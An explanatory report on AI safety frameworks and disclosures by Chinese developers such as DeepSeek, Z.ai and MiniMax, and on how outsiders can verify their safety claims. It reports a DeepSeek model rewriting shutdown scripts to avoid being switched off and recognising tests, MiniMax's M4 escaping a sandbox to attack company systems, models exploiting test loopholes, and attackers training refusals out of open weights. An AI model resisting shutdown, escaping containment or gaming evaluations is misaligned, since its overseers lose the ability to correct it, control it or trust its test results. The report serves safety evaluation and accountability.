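# Safety frameworks published by Chinese AI companies and how to verify their claims

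## What a corporate AI safety framework is and what it means to verify one

A corporate AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says which severe risks it tests for, what results would trigger action, and who decides. The risks are mostly systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from a highly capable general-purpose model, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical misuse, or loss of control. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none from China. Chinese developers have also begun to publish safety policies, test results and release rules, though most of this material is supported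 only by the companies' own statements.

To judge a company's claim that it tested a new model for biological risk before release, an outsider needs to know how the company tested, what it tested and what it found. "Tested" could mean an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or a long trial with working biologists. The company may have tested one version and released another, or tested the model behind filters that some users will not encounter. The claim also leaves out the result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Each of these developers could truthfully have said that it had tested for biological risk before release without disclosing that result.

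### The companies

A review of safety disclosures by the research firm SemiAnalysis covered nine leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became known worldwide in January 2025, when it released a publicly downloadable model that rivalled the best American ones. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, which developers around the world use widely, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Z.ai, the international brand of Zhipu, launched its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax launched M4, which it describes as the most intelligent model it has trained, in December 2026. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops chatbots and video generators. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the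 Hunyuan models. Baidu, the search company, long kept its models closed but then began to release some of its flagship models for download. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, makes the Step models.

SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could find a model-specific safety result published by the company at or before launch for only 1.1% of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately. Based on this record, when a Chinese developer says it tested a model before release, outsiders should expect to find no published result for that model at launch.

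### What a framework contains

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve policies. Biological risk illustrates how they work. A company first describes a path to harm, such as a novice using the model to make a known pathogen. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make that harm possible. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Next, a company says when it will test the model and how much elicitation it will do. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training.

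If the model reaches the threshold, the company must do what it promised: protect the model against theft, limit what users can get from it, and halt release or development if these safeguards fall short. The remaining elements of the framework cover who oversees this process and how the policy changes over time. Some companies also set a red line, a level of risk that the framework says must not be crossed whatever the safeguards. A company can also define a threshold by comparing each new model with a reference model, an existing one whose level is known, instead of describing a dangerous ability directly. DeepSeek does this in the policy it published in December 2026.

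Few policies contain every element. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting release in nine, and a commitment to full elicitation in only seven. Without that last commitment, a company can keep its promise to test by running a weak test and reporting a reassuringly low score. A company could also define only risk tiers that its model has already reached, so that no future result would trigger anything. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, rules this out by committing signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

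People often confuse frameworks with three other kinds of document. One is the model card, which a company releases with a model to describe it and which may include safety test results. Longer versions are called system cards. In a framework, the company says what it will do if a test comes out a certain way, and in a model card it reports how the test came out. A reader needs the threshold from the framework and the score from the model card to tell whether the result is bad by the company's own standard.

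An ethics statement or industry pledge is looser than a safety framework. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, promising to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to build internal structures for safety. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared this text with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul summit earlier in 2024, which Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. Much of the language matches, but the Seoul signatories mainly promised to set red lines and to say what they would do if a model reached them, while the Chinese text has more on data security and a specific line on open-source releases. This difference matters for verification because an outsider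 can hardly tell whether a company is keeping a promise to take threats seriously, but can catch it releasing a model that crosses a red line it set in advance.

A filing is the registration and security assessment that Chinese regulators require before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. The regulator sets the questions for a filing, whereas a company sets its own for a framework. Frameworks are voluntary in most of the world, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have started to write parts of the practice into law.

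### Weights, services and guardrails

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Some companies offer a model as a hosted service, keeping the weights on their own servers and selling access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Others release a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Many companies do both with the same model.

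Hosted models and downloaded weights differ in safety because providers run guardrails (filters and monitors) around hosted models. Guardrails can block a request for a pathogen recipe before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the user. They are separate software on the provider's machines, so downloaded weights do not include them.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much guardrails can affect a model's safety results. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested the model with and without additional guardrails. Under attacks that adapted to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40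 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. These shutdown figures may not reflect how the model behaves outside tests, because Concordia AI often saw signs on benchmarks of this type that the model recognised it was being tested.

This seriously complicates the opening claim. A company that tested for biological risk with its guardrails on and then published the weights tested a different system from the one it released. Biological risk is also the area where Concordia AI found the largest gap. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy provides for tests without service-level safeguards before any release of weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

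A developer can also try to build the protection into the model itself. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Downloaded copies keep such a reduction, but anyone able to modify the model can try to train the missing ability back in. The company cannot recall those copies, whereas it can quickly tighten the guardrails on a hosted service. Open weights do help outsiders check the company's claims, because they can test the exact file it released, and the company cannot quietly change that file afterwards.

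### Three kinds of claim

It helps to sort safety claims into claims about data, testing and risk control, because the evidence for each kind is found in a different place.

Data claims describe what a model was trained on. They include any statement in DeepSeek's *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* about the sources or filtering of training text, and a company's assurance that it removed laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens. The evidence for these claims is the training data, which companies rarely release even when they release the weights. Data claims also affect how to interpret test scores. If the training data contained the test questions, a problem known as contamination, the model may score well from memory.

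A claim about testing covers what a company measured and found. In 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of severe risks in its systems. Digitimes added that the scope and timing of the evaluation remained unavailable and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek had failed. Anyone with access to a model can also test it themselves, which gives outsiders a way to examine a testing claim that they don't have for the data claim.

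A claim about risk control concerns what the company does with the results. DeepSeek says a new ethics committee of at least seven members must approve the release of weights for its more capable models, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The evidence for that would be meeting minutes, sign-offs, and perhaps a release the committee refused. Testing the models would not show whether the committee ever met.

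The opening claim combines two claims. "We tested the model for biological risk" is about testing, but "before release" is about the order of events inside the company, which belongs with risk control. Verification can produce very different results for each.

### Four states of a claim

Claims of the same kind can differ in how far others have confirmed them. From least to most confirmed, a claim can be stated, documented, reproduced or audited. This scale was created for this report and has no standing in law or in the industry.

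A claim is *stated* when the company has asserted it and published nothing behind it. The announcement about biological risk begins here. It may well be true, but a reader can only trust the company or not. (The evaluation that the *South China Morning Post* attributed to DeepSeek falls short even of this, since the company did not confirm it.)

The claim becomes *documented* when the company publishes details that someone could criticize. For the biological test, these are the exact model version, the dates, the tests and their scores, the amount of elicitation, whether guardrails were on, and a comparison, such as with human experts or an older model. A biologist could then object that the questions were too easy, or a careful reader might notice that the model card and the download page list different versions. Readers still have only the company's word that it obtained those scores.

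A claim is *reproduced* when outsiders run the same tests, or close equivalents, and get compatible results. Many tests need no inside access because they can be done as black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, the British and American government institutes published their own findings on hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Concordia AI ran black-box tests on biology and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 exceeded human baselines on selected benchmarks and might lower the knowledge barrier for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences, although its dangerous abilities remained below those of the best open and proprietary models. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work but had no hand in the design and no veto over the findings, and the two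 sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

If DeepSeek had published matching scores of its own, findings like these would reproduce the first half of the opening claim. They could not verify the second half, because no test of a finished model can show what its developer did before releasing it. Concordia AI published its findings in late November 2026, about three months after the date that 0813 in the model's name appears to mark.

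Reproduction also works better for refuting a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than for confirming it. An outsider who elicits the ability has refuted the claim, but failing to elicit it shows much less, because the tester may have used weak elicitation methods or the model may have recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so the developer's own testers can miss dangerous abilities too.

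An *audited* claim is one that an outsider with inside access has confirmed. For the biological test, the auditor would see the dated logs, check that the model in them is the one the company released, and establish who read the results and when. Only an audit gives "before release" real support from outside the company. An auditor can confirm the test's date and score without judging whether it was a good test. A higher state also does not mean that the model is safer, because the confirmed score may be alarming. Two parts of the same claim can be in different states. For example, outsiders could reproduce a company's biology scores while "before release" remained merely stated.

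## What Chinese AI developers have published about safety

To place a company's claim on this scale, an outsider first has to find the claim in the company's own words. Chinese developers publish safety material on their websites, in technical reports, on model download pages, and in statements to the press. An inventory collects this material and records which model version each item covers and when it appeared.

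### How to make an inventory

The search often starts with a news report and works back to the original document. For example, in December 2026 the state-run Chinese newspaper *Global Times* published *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), which said that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reportedly disclosed new restrictions against misuse. Moonshot's part probably refers to its October announcement about Kimi K3.1 Pro. For Alibaba and Tencent, Ma names neither a document nor a model. Until someone finds the originals, those two disclosures are only reported, which is weaker evidence than a statement from the companies themselves. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* is a useful index for such searches because its dated headlines show roughly when each company acted.

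The next step is to identify the exact model version the document covers, since names may differ only by a digit or a date stamp. For example, the British and American government findings on Kimi K3 cannot confirm Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro has reduced hacking ability. The entry should also say whether the company tested the hosted service or the weights alone. Policies and pledges often name no model, and on their own they cannot support a claim about any particular release.

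Finally, the inventory should record when the safety results were published. If they appear after launch, people who downloaded the model on the first day did so without them. A late document is also not proof by itself that the tests were run before the release, although they may have been. Companies can edit a download page at any time, so whoever keeps the inventory should save a dated copy. For older releases, an archived copy may show what the page contained on launch day.

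### The SemiAnalysis count

In its October 2026 review of 857 releases, SemiAnalysis counted a safety disclosure only when it found specific results for a named model, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the Reuters news agency's report. The results could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A single toxicity score would qualify, but a page describing safety training without results would not.

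| Safety results for the release | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Published, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Unexplained remainder | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis could match a published result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%), the total of the top three rows. Antipov's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), another Russian account of the count, gives the figure of 16 late results. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Six of the 31 are counted as neither early (9) nor late (16), perhaps because SemiAnalysis could not date them.

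The 13 in the fourth row also comes from subtraction (857 − 31 − 813). Neither of the Russian accounts explains these releases, nor does China Economic Review. They may be releases for which a company published safety information that SemiAnalysis could not match to a specific model, such as one score for a whole family of models. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share only from 3.6% to 5.1%.

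SemiAnalysis's definition of a release matters more, but the news accounts do not include it. The total of 857 releases in under six years is about 95 per company, or more than one a month, so it almost certainly includes smaller versions, updates and specialised models as well as the flagships.

Counting minor variants as separate releases can raise or lower the percentage. Suppose a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a safety result only for the largest. Its disclosure rate is 12.5% if each size counts as a release, but 100% if the whole family counts as one. If it instead publishes results for all eight sizes but none for a second model that comes in one size, the rate is 89% counting sizes and 50% counting families. Without the list of releases, readers can't tell whether variants raised or lowered the 3.6% figure, so they can't treat it as the share of major models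 with safety results.

Two other findings suggest that variants are not the main reason for the low figure. Antipov reports that 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had no published results, only slightly below the 94.9% for all releases. Reasoning models are usually among a company's more capable products, but they also come in several sizes, so the comparison is imperfect. ПРАЙМ also reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current ability, with public tests for all three of cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control. That finding does not depend on how variants are counted.

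Even the nine releases with results by launch included little information about severe risks. According to Antipov, only four of the launch documents covered behavioural safety, and only three included checks of cyberattack or biological capabilities. At least two of the nine therefore covered neither. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 release came closest to including a full assessment of dangerous capabilities.

Models in some of the 813 releases without a disclosure may have been tested privately. Companies may withhold results because they are embarrassing or would show attackers where a model is weak. DeepSeek reportedly evaluated severe risks in 2025 but published no results, so a count of disclosures would not include that evaluation. Companies may also give test results to Chinese regulators as part of a filing without publishing them. SemiAnalysis could also have missed documents, particularly short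 notices on Chinese-language sites.

SemiAnalysis published the count in its own newsletter, and the count deserves the same scrutiny as a company's claim. To reproduce it, an outsider would need the list of 857 releases, the rule for including them and the document matched to each of the 31. A company could refute its part of the count by pointing to a dated result that SemiAnalysis missed. The three news accounts quote no reply from any of the nine companies.

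### The Industry Alliance's commitments

At least seven of the nine companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which included a promise to test their models before release. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu appear under their familiar names among the 17 first signatories. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and MiniMax signed under its company name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology. The English translation lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a literal version of its Chinese name, so a search for "DeepSeek" would miss it. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the list. The other ten signatories are Huawei, Ant, SenseTime, iFlytek, 360, Megvii, 01.AI, Fourth Paradigm, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company.

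The signatories promise to have specialists attack their models before each release or update, a practice called red-teaming. For large models, they prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities mainly concern whether a model works reliably in ordinary use. The testing promise does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it does not require companies to publish their results.

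Signatories promise to guard against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful or misleading material in the training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and prevent models from revealing business secrets or private information. None of this requires a company to disclose where its training data came from or what it removed, so a signatory could keep all these promises and still leave outsiders unable to check its claims about what the data contains.

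On transparency, companies promise to disclose their safety governance measures and to give clear information about a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They can tell the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means, so a general warning in the terms of service could be enough. This helps explain how most of the nine companies could sign the commitments when so few of their releases came with test results. Releasing a model without test results doesn't prove that a company broke its promises.

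Other parts of the commitments are closer to a safety framework. Each company is to name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team and define "realistic safety risk baselines". A baseline could work like a threshold if the company published it and said what it would do when a model crossed it, but the commitments require neither. They also set no deadlines or penalties. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" but do not name anyone to carry it out.

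State backing gives the pledge more weight than its loose wording might suggest. Singer notes that China's industry ministry guides the Alliance and that CAICT, the think tank behind the commitments, belongs to the same ministry. An earlier pledge, which Alliance working groups helped create in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs a pledge like this may therefore expect a stricter version to become law. It then has a reason to prepare, but outsiders still need evidence that it has done so.

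CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others launched an updated version, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with CAICT leading the launch. Despite its name, this is an industry pledge, not a company's safety framework. Its sponsor is a network of Chinese institutions that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls the China AI Safety & Development Association, formed around the Paris AI summit earlier that year. The full text, which Secrss (2025) reposted from CAICT, keeps the earlier promises on testing, data and transparency almost unchanged. It adds a seventh commitment on international cooperation, and a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings.

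However, the 2025 commitment on frontier research omits the signatories' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications such as robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In its place is a new promise on misuse, which is a different danger from a model that acts against its operator's wishes.

CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure and test verification. Either would help outsiders, provided the results named a model version. By the end of July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories had reportedly described how they were carrying out the original commitments, though these descriptions are the companies' own statements. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT has launched a 2026 round of safety evaluations.

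DeepSeek's position in this follow-up is unclear. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in October 2025, describes it as conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments. However, the July 2025 text comes from the members of the sponsoring network and has no list of company signatories. DeepSeek's absence may reflect how the organisers set up the second round, and is weak evidence that it had withdrawn its earlier promises.

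### Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because the signatories agreed to publish a safety framework. Singer reports that Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others beforehand. AI Frontiers refers to Chinese signatories in the plural, which suggests others joined later.

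Sources disagree about whether Z.ai fulfilled its commitments. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese signatories had done so by October 2025, and Z.ai is missing from METR's December 2025 list. But a November 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Z.ai as having a published framework with implementation in progress. The same table lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories.

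The disagreement could come from different standards. A short policy might count as a framework for the Future of Life Institute but lack the thresholds that METR looks for. Z.ai might also have published a framework but failed to fulfil the commitments, in which case AI Frontiers and the Future of Life Institute would both be right. The Institute's table has no title or date for the document, so the entry for Z.ai should remain "stated" until someone finds the framework and checks it for thresholds and promised actions.

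The clearest Chinese example of a framework in 2025 came from outside the nine companies. According to AI Frontiers, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI that July, along with results from tests of frontier risks. Chinese companies therefore had a detailed domestic model to follow, but its publication doesn't show whether any of them adopted it.

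### The company inventory

The table covers documents and announcements from the nine companies. Where an item contains several claims, the last column gives the state of each.

| Company | Document or announcement | Date | Kind of claim | State of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Risk control | Stated; delivery of a framework disputed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Z.ai | Industry Alliance commitments | December 2024 | Data, testing, risk control | Stated |
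| ByteDance | AI data and safety department | August 2026 | Data | Reported only |
| Z.ai | Safety material for GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Testing | Documented in part |
| ByteDance | Alignment and Preparedness department | October 2026 | Risk control | Stated |
| Moonshot | Reduced hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Testing, risk control | Stated |
| DeepSeek | Systemic risk policy | December 2026 | Risk control | Rules documented; compliance stated |
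| MiniMax | Abilities and restrictions of M4 | December 2026 | Testing, risk control | Stated |
| Alibaba, Tencent | New restrictions against misuse | By December 2026 | Risk control | Reported only |
| StepFun | None identified | – | – | – |

Much of this appeared after 15 September 2026, the cutoff for SemiAnalysis's count. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that companies' tighter disclosure rules for frontier models were "a defining shift" in the Chinese industry. Yet most of the later items would not qualify as disclosures in a new count. ByteDance announced a department and DeepSeek published a policy, but neither is a test result for a named model. MiniMax's statement about M4 comes closest and might qualify, depending on how specific the published results were.

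**Z.ai.** Of the launch documents in SemiAnalysis's count, GLM-5.3's is the best place to start checking a Chinese company's published test results. Concordia AI's newsletter noted a staged release of the model in September 2026. If Z.ai tested the model at one stage and opened it to the public at a later one, the results may not apply to both stages.

**ByteDance.** Seed, the ByteDance unit that develops its AI models, has created a safety department. The news became public on 13 October 2026, when the Chinese news site The Paper reported a leaked internal email, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). ByteDance then said it created the department to make agents safer and to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) reported the same day. Two days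 later, AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that the company was searching worldwide for ten researchers.

The Paper described Seed as the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a department for advanced AI risks, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). That is surprising, because 17 companies had promised 22 months earlier to set up specialised safety teams. The other companies may have teams that work on content and security rather than advanced AI risks, or they may not have kept the promise. Outsiders cannot easily tell, since the commitments do not require companies to say who is on these teams. For ByteDance, job advertisements and research papers could confirm that the department exists and is growing. To show that the department affects releases, ByteDance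 would have to publish more, such as its test results for the next Seed model.

ByteDance has another new unit with "safety" in its name. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level department outside Seed, led by former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. The department grew out of a data team from 2023. It sources and cleans data for ByteDance's models, manages the data's quality, and produces synthetic (computer-generated) data. Its records would be useful for checking claims about training data.

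To say that a model's hacking ability has fallen, Moonshot must have measured it before and after the change. An outsider with the weights of K3.1 Pro can repeat the second measurement, but the first requires the model as it was before the change, which Moonshot has good reason to withhold. Kimi K3 is an imperfect substitute because K3.1 Pro may differ from it in many other ways. Moonshot could make its claim much easier to assess by publishing both scores and the tests behind them.

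MiniMax has made alarming claims about M4, whereas most companies' safety claims are reassuring. Ma reports that, according to MiniMax, M4 broke published cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and found and fixed many serious flaws in widely used types of software. MiniMax also says M4 combined several weaknesses to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and attack the company's infrastructure. The company says it strengthened its systems in response.

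These claims also advertise how capable M4 is, so a reader should not accept them just because they read like a confession. Some can be checked directly. Cryptographers could verify a broken scheme if MiniMax published the method, and software maintainers could confirm flaws that it reported to them. Testing the public model is less useful, because MiniMax says it restricted some of that model's capabilities and will offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. If outsiders can't reproduce the results with the public model, the restrictions may be working, or the claims may have been exaggerated.

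**DeepSeek.** Of the documents in the table, DeepSeek's policy comes closest to a corporate safety framework. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 before the policy appeared, so those results can't be used to check whether DeepSeek follows it. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking by agents, which means finding a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task. This work may make a model more trustworthy, but an inventory should list it as research unless DeepSeek ties it to results for a released version.

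**Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun.** Alibaba's short entry is the most important gap, because so many developers build on Qwen. SemiAnalysis's 31 matched releases may well include Qwen models, but the news accounts do not break the figure down by company. Anyone relying on a particular Qwen model should check its technical report and download page for a safety score that names the same version. It is worth doing the same for Tencent's Hunyuan models, where the reported restrictions may lead to a fuller document. This inventory lists only the 2024 commitments for Baidu and nothing for StepFun. Either company could have published results that belong among the 31, so it is worth searching their model pages and asking them directly.

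## DeepSeek's risk policy and its conditions for releasing model weights

DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December 2026 in the transparency centre on its website. The twelve-page document is titled *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which suggests a longer internal version exists. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), it concerns systemic risks from dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both helpful and harmful ends. The fullest press account is 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), written for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx.

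In the same document, DeepSeek repeats its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and let users keep their data on their own machines. The policy therefore sets out which models DeepSeek will offer for download and on what conditions.

### Risk areas and release channels

DeepSeek assesses four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that loss of control also covers models that copy or improve themselves without human direction.

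DeepSeek releases models through a hosted service (its website and API) and as downloadable weights, and it must approve a model separately for each. This is sensible because only the hosted service has guardrails.

### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek evaluates a model in three steps. It first assesses capability, for example whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw. It then assesses propensity, or whether the model tends to use that capability. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives deception as an example, distinguishing a model that can deceive people but is not inclined to from one that does so readily. Finally, DeepSeek assesses whether the safeguards available in the chosen channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

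A reassuring propensity result is weaker evidence of safety for downloadable weights than for a hosted service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights can train the model further, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. The framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, is general guidance for developers and does not commit Z.ai to specific release rules.

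Press accounts differ on which models DeepSeek must test without guardrails. TechNode and 刘 report that the requirement covers every candidate for open-weight release, while 程 lists it among the conditions for the middle of the policy's three tiers. The broader reading makes more sense, because DeepSeek can hardly choose a tier for a downloadable model without knowing how the model behaves without guardrails.

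Testing a model without filters still does not show the worst that a user could do with it. The press accounts describe tests without DeepSeek's server-side safeguards, but they do not mention tests in which DeepSeek modifies the model as an attacker would. For example, a model that refuses 95 of 100 hacking requests without filters would look fairly safe in an ordinary test, but an attacker could train it to stop refusing and then use its hacking ability. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate such tampering before any open-weight release, because ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour. If DeepSeek does not do this, its tests could seriously understate the risk of releasing weights.

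DeepSeek then combines the test results with a model of how harm could occur. For each harm, it records the severity, the likelihood, and the uncertainty and its sources. It also estimates how much risk the release adds by itself (its marginal contribution) and how much it adds to a growing total (its cumulative contribution).

### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each candidate in one of three tiers for each risk area. It uses two sets of reference models, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models available only through controlled access, such as an API.

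A model is L1 in a risk area if it falls below the strongest open-weight reference model. Once it passes the applicable safety assessment, DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights.

L2 covers models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but remain below the controlled-access frontier. For these models, DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which examines how close the model comes to causing an unacceptable outcome. It must also apply its safeguards strictly, favouring those that keep working after release, and get explicit approval from its ethics committee. For an open-weight release, it must also complete the tests without guardrails and consider releasing the model in stages.

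DeepSeek classifies a model as L3 if it matches or exceeds the controlled-access frontier. Its weights must stay private unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and DeepSeek records that margin internally. The ethics committee must also approve the release, according to Yicai Global.

The accounts differ on what DeepSeek compares. 程 defines L1 by a model's risk, whereas 刘 defines it by capability. For example, a model might be slightly worse at hacking than the strongest open-weight model but much more willing to help with an attack. It would be L1 if ranked by capability but could be L2 if ranked by risk. To reproduce a classification, an outsider would need to know which measure DeepSeek used.

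The conditions for the hosted service are also less clear than those for weights. 程's account lists committee approval as a general condition for L2, but 刘 and Yicai Global mention it only for open-weight releases, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek could put an L2 model on its website without the committee's approval.

### A model that leads only in cyber offence

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that trails the strongest open-weight models in chemistry and biology, manipulation, and loss of control. In cyber offence, it beats all of them but trails the best hosted models. DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so the model is L1 in the first three areas and L2 in cyber offence, even though its average test score might look unremarkable.

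A download contains the whole model, so DeepSeek cannot release the weights for three risk areas and withhold them for the fourth. The area with the highest risk tier therefore determines the conditions for release. If that area were cyberattacks, DeepSeek would test the model without guardrails, compare its hacking ability with the red line for cyberattacks, and add safeguards that still work after download. It would then consider a staged release and ask the committee for approval. The other three areas would need only the standard assessment.

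Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered broader access and the API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. DeepSeek has promised only to consider a staged release for L2 models, so it remains free to publish everything on the first day.

If the model matched the best hosted systems in cyber offence, it would be L3 even if it trailed in everything else. DeepSeek could keep the weights private and offer the model through its API, provided it judged the hosted version acceptable. It could also pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot says it removed a dangerous capability from Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model altered this way would need new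 tests, including an attempt to train the capability back in.

### Where the red lines come from

DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. The first version came out in July 2025. The laboratory had proposed part of the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which describes a "yellow line" that warns when a system's capabilities approach a dangerous level.

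The framework's red lines are unacceptable outcomes in five areas: cyber offence, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek's four areas are the same, except that it combines chemistry and biology.

The biological red line in the 2025 version includes "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). To detect signs of this, the framework prescribes tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biological research. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work proceeds. If a model crosses a red line, its development or release can be restricted.

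A test score alone cannot establish that a model has crossed a red line, because the line describes harm in the world. Tse and colleagues, who adopt the lines from version 2.0, set thresholds by considering four things together:

- the environment in which people will use the model, including who can monitor it;
- the source of the threat, such as a malicious user or a fault in the model;
- the capabilities that make the harm possible, especially any that an attacker would otherwise lack;
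- society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand the harm and recover.

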